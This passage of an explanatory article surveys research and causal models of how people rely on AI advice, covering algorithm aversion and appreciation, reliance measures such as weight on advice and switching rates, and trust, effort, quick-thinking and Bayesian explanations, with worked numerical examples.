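# Causal models of human reliance on AI advice and their use in design

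## What reliance on AI advice means and how it is measured

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which a person's decision depends on what an AI system recommends. It matters wherever software makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, or a judge receives a score for the chance of re-arrest. These people can make mistakes by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. A causal model of reliance is an account of what produces these mistakes, precise enough to predict what people would do if a designer changed the interface, the explanation or the AI's behaviour.

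Two well-known sets of experiments on reliance seem to contradict each other. In one, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the other, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to identical advice credited to other people.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The largest had 1,036 online participants. Their task was to forecast where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, given facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports. The researchers randomly assigned participants to make ten forecasts and learn the true ranks, see the model's ten forecasts with the true ranks, do both, or do neither. Participants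 then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would determine a bonus of up to $1.

*Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching page that reruns the analysis on the published data, reports that 302 of the 528 participants who had not seen the model perform chose it (57%), compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Fewer people chose the model after seeing it perform even though it missed the true rank by only 4.3 places on average, while participants missed by 8.3. Seeing their own errors had no detectable effect on participants' choices. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better, but people in these groups were still among the least likely to bet on it.

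*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) varied only the label on the advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the estimate, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. People who read about an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice, and people who read about other participants moved 30%. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers tried to predict the attraction result, they expected on average that people would favour the human advice.

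Logg and her co-authors studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm succeed or fail, and they mostly compared the algorithm with other people. Dietvorst and his co-authors varied whether people had seen the algorithm perform, and in four of their five studies the alternative was the participant's own judgment. To test the effect of the alternative, Logg and colleagues used the airline task, showed nobody any past performance, and randomly varied the alternative. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own. But the alternative cannot explain all of algorithm aversion. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the algorithm and another participant, and those who had seen the algorithm perform were again less likely to choose it.

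Reliance also depends on who receives the advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and an online sample of 301 lay people. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than the lay participants'.

"Appreciation" is a comparison with human advice, so people can prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway toward the single guess and all the way to the algorithm's advice. They moved 24% of the way toward the single guess and 34% toward the algorithm's advice, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell further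 short of the best use of it.

### Reliance, trust and the two errors

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the AI under uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence (a person's belief that their own answer is right) also affect what people do. Questionnaire studies have documented cases in which people's stated trust did not match their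 behaviour.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

Researchers use these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them by how they judge reliance. Ten compare only the advice with the final decision, so they count any wrong answer shared with the AI as overreliance. Another ten also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Schemmer and his co-authors use "appropriate reliance" more strictly, only for cases of complementary performance, where the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Appropriate reliance and complementary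 performance are worth distinguishing, since a person can make some errors of reliance and still achieve complementary performance.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

Most measures of reliance come from the judge-advisor system, a procedure that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The judge, who makes the decision, first answers a question alone, then sees the advisor's advice and gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis use a version of this procedure.

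For numerical answers the standard measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person first guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 150. They move 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, so the weight is 10 ÷ 23, or 0.43. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It can also fall below 0 when someone moves away from the advice, or above 1 when they overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues reset such values to 0 or 1. A mean weight of 0.45 could arise because everyone moves a little less than halfway to the advice, or because 45% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so it doesn't measure whether people were right to rely on the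 advice. In the weight-guessing experiment the advice was nearly perfect, so relying on it more meant greater accuracy, but relying on bad advice to the same degree would be a mistake.

For yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of cases in which the person changes their answer after seeing the advice. Some researchers count it over all cases and others only over the cases where person and AI first disagreed. To bring in the truth, Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements in two:

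- Correct switching (their "relative AI reliance"): of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Correct self-reliance (their "relative self-reliance"): of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stayed put.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

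### A worked example

A person answers 100 yes-or-no cases, giving a first answer to each before seeing an AI's advice. The first answer matches the AI's in 70 cases, and the shared answer is right in 62 of them. In the other 30 cases they disagree, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right. The AI is right in 18 of these cases and the person in 12. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. The person changes no answers in the 70 cases where they agreed.

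| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 62 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Agreement on an error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Good advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Bad advice adopted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Correct self-reliance |

The person gets 62 + 12 = 74 right alone and 62 + 12 + 6 = 80 right with the advice. The AI alone also gets 62 + 18 = 80 right, so the person could have reached the same score with less effort by always following its advice.

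Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the AI's accuracy equals the share of cases where people correctly follow it plus the share where they wrongly override it. People's final accuracy equals the share where they correctly follow the AI plus the share where they correctly override it. They therefore improve on the AI only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. In this example, the person overrides the AI 12 times, 6 rightly and 6 wrongly, so their final accuracy equals the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a design has done, since two designs can raise it equally while one makes people override more and the other less.

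The correct switching rate in the example is 12 ÷ 18, or 67%, and the correct self-reliance rate is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. The two rates should be read together, because someone who hardly ever switches will score high on self-reliance even if they can't tell right advice from wrong. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, correct self-reliance was 72% and correct switching was 30%. These participants therefore switched from a right answer to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Their 72% reflects a reluctance to switch more than an ability to recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took it as a sign of that ability. A second group, which also saw the words that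 had most influenced the AI, switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell them apart.

### Why agreement is not reliance

Studies often report how often the final decision matches the AI's advice. In the example, the two match in 88 of 100 cases, the original 70 plus the 18 switches. This agreement rate overstates reliance, because the person would have given the same answer in the original 70 cases without the AI. A second person whose first answers matched the AI's in 88 cases and who never switched would also have an agreement rate of 88%, even though the advice changed none of their decisions.

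A decision depends on advice if the person would have decided differently without it. Researchers cannot determine this from final decisions alone, however many they collect.

The same problem affects overreliance. The AI is wrong in 20 of the 100 cases, and the person's final answer matches it in 14 of them, an apparent overreliance rate of 70%. In 8 of the 14, the person had already made the same error. The advice may have done harm there by confirming a mistake that more thought would have caught, but the record contains no evidence of this. The advice demonstrably turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 6 cases. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude all cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's. As a result, their measures don't capture false reassurance, which could be a serious harm in fields such as medicine.

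### Separating how much people rely from how well

A person can score badly by relying on the AI too often or too seldom. A person can also rely on it about as often as they should and choose the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, designed a measure that separates these two failings. They define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

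reliance level = Pr(final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

In the example this is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. Guo and her co-authors then compare the person's score with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in cases of that sort, and picks whichever has the better chance. Four scores are needed:

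- The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two sources. In the example it is 80.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score the rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the person's actual score, also 80.

The distance from baseline to benchmark is the most that combining person and AI could add. Dividing by that distance puts the two losses on a common scale:

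reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

These measures depend on what the rational decision-maker can know. Suppose the 30 disputed cases include 20 with complete files, where the AI is right 16 times, and 10 with incomplete files, where it is right only twice. Nothing else visible separates good advice from bad. The rational policy is to follow the AI on complete files and the person's own answer on incomplete ones, which gives 62 + 16 + 8 = 86 right answers. This policy follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%, so the real person, who follows it in 60%, underrelies slightly. A rational decision-maker limited to following the AI in 18 of the 30 would reject its answer on two complete files, lose 0.6 of a right answer on each on average, and end at 84.8.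 The reliance loss is therefore 1.2 ÷ 6, or 0.2. The discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, is 4.8 ÷ 6, or 0.8, and makes up most of this person's total loss.

If we assume instead that the rational decision-maker could spot every error, the benchmark rises to 92, the ideal reliance level becomes exactly 60%, and the whole loss is a failure of discrimination. This second calculation relies on hindsight, a problem that also arises in real data when every case is unique, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues therefore compute the benchmark twice, once with hindsight as an upper bound and once with similar cases grouped together as a lower bound. The benchmark is also fairer than the everyday definition of appropriate reliance, which counts people as overreliant even when they miss AI errors that follow no detectable pattern.

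Guo and her co-authors applied the measure to published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people overrely. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but the reliance loss was very small and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. A designer who acted on the original interpretation might have tried to make people more sceptical of all the AI's answers, when they lacked a way to tell which ones to doubt. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so complementary performance was close to impossible whatever the design.

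### What asking for a first answer changes

All these measures depend on what the person would have answered alone, so the judge-advisor procedure asks for an answer before showing the advice. Asking may change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer and keep their final answer closer to it than they otherwise would. Reliance would then be lower in the experiment than in real use. Answering first also makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which might help them notice when the advice is bad. In many real decisions, people don't answer first, because the recommendation is already on the screen when they open the file.

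An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, tested this directly. Participants judged whether a defendant would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, and the other predicted first and then revised. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear differences between the groups in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, so similar accuracy need not mean that people used the advice equally well. This evidence is not enough to assume that asking for a prediction first is harmless, or to say how much distortion it causes.

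Researchers can study reliance without asking people for an answer before they see the advice. One way is to randomly assign some people to work without the AI and use their answers as the comparison. This gives the average effect of the advice on accuracy, but doesn't identify which person would have changed which answer. Another way is to infer the missing first answer with a statistical model of each person's decisions, which requires further assumptions.

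### Causes, interventions, mediators and confounders

Asking for a first answer is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system, such as the interface, with the rest left to respond. One thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Random assignment is the most reliable way to test this, because chance alone decides who receives the change, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The label in the weight-guessing experiment and the practice round in the airline experiment were both interventions of this kind.

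Knowing that an intervention works does not reveal how. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that seeing the model err lowers confidence in it and that lower confidence then leads people to bet against it. As a causal diagram, a drawing in which an arrow from A to B says that changing A would change B, the proposal looks like this:

seeing the model's forecasts → confidence in the model → choosing the model

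Confidence is the mediator here, the variable through which the cause has its effect. The data fit this path, since in all four studies that varied what people saw, the estimated effect through confidence in the model was statistically distinguishable from zero, while the estimated effect through confidence in the human forecaster was not. The diagram also needs an arrow directly from seeing the forecasts to choosing the model, because people who had watched the model perform avoided it more than their stated confidence in it could explain.

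A different intervention also made people less likely to choose the model, but apparently for a different reason. In a study of 206 people who had all seen both forecasters, the researchers varied how close a forecast had to be to earn money. When the margin was generous, fewer people chose the model. People in this group were about as confident in the model as those in the other groups, but more confident in themselves. Encouraging use of the model would need a different remedy in each situation.

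The diagram's arrow from confidence to choice is less secure than its start, because participants were randomly assigned to see the model's forecasts or not, but were not assigned a level of confidence. Comfort with statistics, for example, might make a person both more confident in the model and more willing to bet on it. It would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together without one causing the other, and the diagram would need arrows from it to both confidence and choice. Participants in all five studies also rated their confidence after they had chosen, so some of those who had just bet against the model may have lowered their rating to match. Choice may therefore partly affect reported confidence. A stronger test would use a separate intervention to change people's confidence in the model directly, and then observe what they choose.

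## Four explanations of why people follow or ignore AI advice

The oldest of the four explanations is that people rely on a system to the extent that they trust it. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues proposed fits this explanation. The other three are based on the effort of checking advice, the difference between quick and deliberate thinking, and the way people combine the AI's evidence with their own. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so a designer who picks the wrong explanation may make changes to the interface that have no effect or do harm.

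### Trust against self-confidence

The trust explanation comes from research on people who supervise industrial machinery. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in running the system by hand:

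automation's performance → trust → reliance ← self-confidence ← own performance

The arrow from self-confidence is negative, because people who are surer of themselves rely less.

The evidence came from four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992). Operators could leave three controllers on automatic or take over. After a fault, trust changed gradually over several trials. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. These figures overstate what trust and self-confidence explain by themselves, because the model also includes the biases.

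Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into equations. Experience first changes what the operator believes about the automation and about their own manual control. The two attitudes then follow those beliefs with a delay:

trust = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × current belief about the automation

self-confidence = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × current belief about one's own control

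preference = trust − self-confidence

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast attitudes change. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold and to manual control when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, they keep using the current mode.

This example uses s = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27, as Gao and Lee did, but leaves out the random noise in their model. An operator starts on automatic control with trust of 1 and a steady self-confidence of 0.6. The automation then fails completely for two steps, and the operator sees this at once. Trust drops to 0.5 and then 0.25, so the preference goes from 0.4 to −0.1 and then −0.35, and the operator takes over at the second step. After the repair, trust climbs to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.91. The operator returns to automatic control only at the third step, after working by hand for two steps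 longer than necessary.

That recovery assumes the operator can see the repaired automation working. Operators can judge some automation only while using it, so one who has given up on it may never learn that it has improved. Lee and See (2004) suggest this as one reason trust often fails to recover fully. Their review, *Trust in automation*, extended the explanation well beyond process control. In their account, trust and reliance form a loop, because people who distrust automation don't use it and so learn little that could change their minds.

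Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people running a simulated plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in four conditions. They chose several of the model's settings to fit these same data. The result therefore shows that the model can reproduce the pattern, which is easier than out-of-sample prediction (prediction about people, cases or designs not used to build the model).

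Lee and See trace trust to beliefs about what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). They also report evidence that self-confidence affects both trust and reliance. When a car navigation aid made errors, both fell further among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own route-finding, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

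On this explanation, people overrely on a system when they trust it more than its ability warrants or have less self-confidence than their own ability warrants, and they underrely in the opposite cases. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust" by showing the system's past performance, including how it varies with the situation, revealing intermediate results, and explaining what the system is for. Showing the variation is important because a person whose trust is right on average can still follow the AI in the wrong cases, a failure that Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

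People can also rely on a system even when they have little trust in its ability. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this partly to social barriers that make it harder to ask human experts, a factor that a comparison of trust with self-confidence leaves out.

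### The effort of checking

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored untrusted automation more often. A participant in a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), likewise said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust may therefore affect reliance by influencing whether people check the advice.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice with costs and benefits. People can accept the advice, verify it, or do the task themselves, and they tend towards whichever option offers them the best return for the effort. For the choice between accepting and verifying, the argument comes down to an inequality. A person checks when

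p × q × V > C

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking would catch and correct the error, V is what a right answer is worth to them compared with a wrong one, and C is the cost of checking in time and effort. The causal chain is:

cost and expected benefit of checking → checking → errors caught → reliance on wrong advice

Suppose a right answer earns $1, the person thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and they expect to catch three errors in four. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 × $1, or 15 cents. If the effort feels like a cost of 18 cents, they accept the advice unchecked. A change to any one term can reverse the decision:

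| Change | Expected gain from checking | Cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 cents | 18 cents | Accept |
| The person thinks the AI is wrong 30% of the time | 22.5 cents | 18 cents | Check |
| Checking catches 95% of errors | 19 cents | 18 cents | Check |
| A right answer earns $1.50 | 22.5 cents | 18 cents | Check |
| A clearer display makes checking easier | 15 cents | 10 cents | Check |
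| The person thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time | 7.5 cents | 18 cents | Accept |

If the beliefs about the AI listed in the table are correct, a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. When the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the person checks its advice and misses a quarter of the errors, so 7.5% of final answers are wrong. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the person stops checking, so 10% of final answers are wrong.

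This arithmetic assumes that checking never leads someone to reject good advice. Suppose it leads people to reject 5% of good advice, and the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases. Checking would then correct 3.75 answers in 100 and spoil 4.75. Accepting all the advice would be better even if checking took no time or effort, although a researcher would record every accepted error as overreliance.

Many experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. In one experiment, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage it concerned. In another, checking the AI's list of ingredients was about as hard as estimating the meal's calories directly. Such explanations leave the effort of checking, C, almost unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help more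 on harder tasks, where they save more work, and that easier-to-check explanations would reduce overreliance more. Their five experiments with mazes supported both predictions.

The remedy is to make checking easier or more effective, or to make accuracy matter more to the person. Underreliance is harder to explain this way. But when people give a first answer before seeing the advice, keeping that answer takes the least effort, so a person who does not think the advice is worth examining may keep it. If so, the same reluctance to check would produce overreliance when the advice is already on the screen and underreliance when it arrives after a first answer.

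### Quick and deliberate thinking

The effort explanation assumes that people weigh up whether to check. Another possibility is that they often accept advice before any such question arises. Psychologists who hold a dual-process theory distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which relies on mental shortcuts, from slow, effortful analysis. Mosier and colleagues applied a similar idea to pilots who followed faulty flight systems. They coined the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they use a machine's suggestion as a shortcut in place of looking for information themselves. As a chain:

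advice appears → quick acceptance → final answer

something prompts reflection → deliberate examination of the advice → final answer

The matching remedy is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that interrupts quick thinking. The program might make people wait before it shows an explanation, or ask for their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These features make people think but don't give them a new way to tell good advice from bad.

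The quick-thinking and effort explanations both predict that people will accept advice without checking it, but for different reasons. If people choose not to check because it takes too much effort, then paying them more for accuracy should make them check more, and a reminder to think should have no effect by itself. If they accept advice out of habit, the reminder should work even when the effort and rewards stay the same, while higher pay should work only if it happens to prompt them to reflect.

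Forcing functions cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because they change both how much people reflect and what they gain by accepting advice. A compulsory wait, for example, prompts reflection but also removes the time saved by accepting immediately. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore reinterpret forcing as a change in cost. They also allow that people may weigh costs subconsciously, which makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. A clean test would need a prompt to reflect that takes no extra time and carries no information about the task.

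### Combining two sources of evidence

None of these explanations specifies what a person who does examine the advice should conclude. The belief-updating explanation treats the AI's recommendation as a piece of evidence that the person adds to their own:

own evidence and AI's advice → weight given to each → combined belief → decision

The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and one of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence for a claim counts as positive and evidence against it as negative. The person's belief is then a weighted sum:

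final log-odds = a × log-odds from own evidence + b × log-odds from the AI

Suppose someone is judging whether a claim is true, and half of such claims are true. Their own evidence supports a probability of 30% and the AI gives 80%. Both figures are calibrated, meaning that claims given a probability of 70%, for example, are true 70% of the time. If the two sources are also independent, the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 1. The log-odds of −0.85 and 1.39 then add up to 0.54, or a probability of 63%, so the person should accept the claim.

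Now suppose the person gives their own evidence double weight. The sum becomes −0.31, or a probability of 42%, and they reject the claim. A second person weighs their own evidence correctly but gives the AI's advice half the weight it deserves. Their sum is −0.15, or 46%, and they reject it too.

The first person is overconfident and needs feedback on how often their own judgments are right. The second undervalues the AI and needs evidence of how often the AI is right. A record of accepted and rejected advice is not enough to tell them apart, because the first person's log-odds are always exactly twice the second person's. Their stated probabilities differ but always fall on the same side of 50%.

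Asking people for a probability before they see the advice would distinguish overconfidence from undervaluing the AI. If the evidence supports 30%, the overconfident person would say about 16% because they read too much into it, while the person who undervalues the AI would say 30%. At least one fact-checking experiment has measured how much each error contributes to people's mistakes.

A designer who tried to fix the wrong error might seem to succeed. If the overconfident person also learned to double the AI's weight, the two exaggerations would balance and every yes-or-no answer would be correct. But the person would be 75% sure of a claim when they should be only 63% sure, which would matter if they had to be 70% sure before acting.

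The two errors may also reinforce each other. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, review studies in which people never learned the right answers and judged an AI's accuracy by whether it agreed with them when they felt sure. An overconfident person who did this would blame the AI for some of their own mistakes and so give its advice too little weight.

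When true and false are not equally likely at the outset, the formula also needs a term for the starting odds, or base rate. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that much overreliance comes from leaving this term out. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and an AI flags 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Someone who ignored the base rate and assumed the disease was equally likely to be present or absent would estimate 99%. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that asks for the user's own estimate, then shows the AI's suggestion and error rates, and finally computes the combined probability.

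### Counting the same evidence twice

The 63% in the fact-checking example is correct only if the person and the AI draw on separate evidence. Suppose instead that a doctor and an AI have read the same X-ray, and the AI's estimate already reflects everything the doctor noticed. The doctor puts the chance of disease at 70% and the AI at 80%. The right answer is 80%, because the doctor has nothing to add. A doctor who treated the two opinions as independent would multiply odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 4 to 1 and reach 90%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

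It can also cause disagreement with good advice. If the doctor's reading had suggested only 15%, the right answer would still be 80%, but the doctor would arrive at 41% and reject the diagnosis. The doctor would have judged the strength of each source correctly, but would look overconfident to an observer.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of when such a person is better off with an AI. Their general result is that

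reduction in error from adding the AI = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

AI advice that adds new information can be far more useful than the AI's performance alone suggests. With the rare disease above, a flag from an equally accurate doctor would also mean only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the AI are independent and both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. Even a very accurate AI adds very little if it mostly repeats what the doctor already knows.

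To study the penalty, Amin and colleagues imagine that the person and the AI each see some of a large pool of clues about an unknown quantity and estimate it from them. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let P be the strength of what anyone would know beforehand, H the strength of the person's information and A that of the AI's. The person alone has an average squared error of 1 ÷ (P + H), and the AI alone 1 ÷ (P + A). For a person who neglects the overlap, the error with AI advice is

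1 ÷ T + 2λA ÷ T², where T = P + H + A

The first part is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. In the table, P and H are 1 and λ is two-thirds.

| Strength of the AI (A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects overlap, with AI | Ideal use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
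| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weak AI makes this person's estimates slightly worse. With the middle AI, the two achieve complementary performance, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. The strongest AI also improves the person's estimates, but the AI alone would do better still. If the person used the advice ideally, the two together would do better than either alone in every row.

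When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps someone who neglects the overlap. Above one half, the AI helps only if its strength exceeds (P + H) × (2λ − 1). Above a second cutoff, three-quarters for these values of P and H, the combination never beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it learns from the same kinds of sources. If so, making the AI more accurate would not remove the double-counting.

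The paper recommends training AI systems on what people miss, and designing interfaces or training that help people separate what is new in the advice from what they already know. The model is theoretical, and the paper leaves measuring overlap in real settings, among other tasks, for later work. But it cites experiments showing that people neglect correlation, and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

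### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations can all be true of one person at different moments, and they overlap. Trust, for instance, is closely related to the p in the effort inequality and to the weight b on the AI's evidence. But the explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant.

| What changes | Trust | Effort | Quick thinking | Belief updating |
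|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | No effect | More pay, more checking | No effect, unless it prompts reflection | No effect |
| Ease of checking | No effect | Easier checking, less overreliance | No effect | No effect, until a check turns up new evidence |
| A reminder to think that costs no time | No effect | No effect | Less automatic acceptance | No effect |
| The AI's known track record | Reliance follows it, with a delay | A worse record, more checking | Little effect | Changes the weight on the AI |
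| The AI's stated confidence in one case | Little effect | May change which cases people check | Little effect | Reliance follows it, case by case |

Trust and belief updating are the hardest pair to separate, since a good track record should increase reliance under both. But a general level of trust carries over from one case to the next, whereas a person who combines evidence should rely on the AI more when it is confident and they are not. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments by Tejeda and colleagues in which people did this. Their reliance depended on their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy, and was close to the best possible strategy. Steyvers and Kumar add that people in the algorithm-aversion experiments chose only once and did not learn the result, so those experiments could not show whether people use advice selectively.

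Evidence on effort and trust is mixed. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research in which a combination of trust and self-confidence, but not task difficulty, affected when people chose to switch automation on. When the automation is always present, difficulty does affect how much people depend on it. The effort of checking advice may therefore matter more once the advice is on the screen than when people are deciding whether to ask for it.

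Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, set a trust model directly against a cost-benefit model. They recorded 245 people judging incomes with AI advice, and the model with a changing, hidden level of trust predicted acceptance better. But the cost-benefit model contained no cost of checking. It gave each option a value:

value of accepting = (1 + λ) × c − λ

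value of rejecting = 1 − (1 + λ) × c

Here c is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and λ is now the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the reward for a right one. Accepting the advice has the higher value whenever c is above one half, whatever the penalty. The model's poorer predictions are therefore evidence against the idea that people simply compare the AI's chances of being right and wrong, but not about whether people skip checks that take too much effort.

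## Causal diagrams of AI-assisted decisions

Each of the four explanations came with a short chain of arrows. A formal causal diagram uses the same notation but has to be complete. Where it has no arrow between two variables, the researcher is claiming that neither directly changes the other. This makes a diagram easier to prove wrong than a verbal explanation. Take the claim that explanations affect reliance only by raising trust:

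explanation → trust → reliance

In this diagram, an intervention can affect only the variables downstream of it. Adding an explanation should therefore change both trust and reliance. Forcing people to follow the AI, for instance by removing the option to override it, should leave trust unchanged.

The diagram also implies that, among people with the same level of trust, those who saw an explanation should rely on the AI as much as those who did not. If they rely on it more, either the explanation also affects reliance in some way other than through trust, or a confounder affects both trust and reliance. The airline-forecasting data of Dietvorst and colleagues failed a test of this kind, so their diagram needed an extra arrow from seeing the forecasts to choosing the model.

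### What an explanation can teach

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, and Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, used causal diagrams to work out why. They examined 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and found that the behavioural measures of understanding all concerned one of three things:

- The task's true rule, which links each case to the right answer.
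- The model's rule, which links each case to the AI's answer.
- The model's errors, which are the cases where the two rules disagree.

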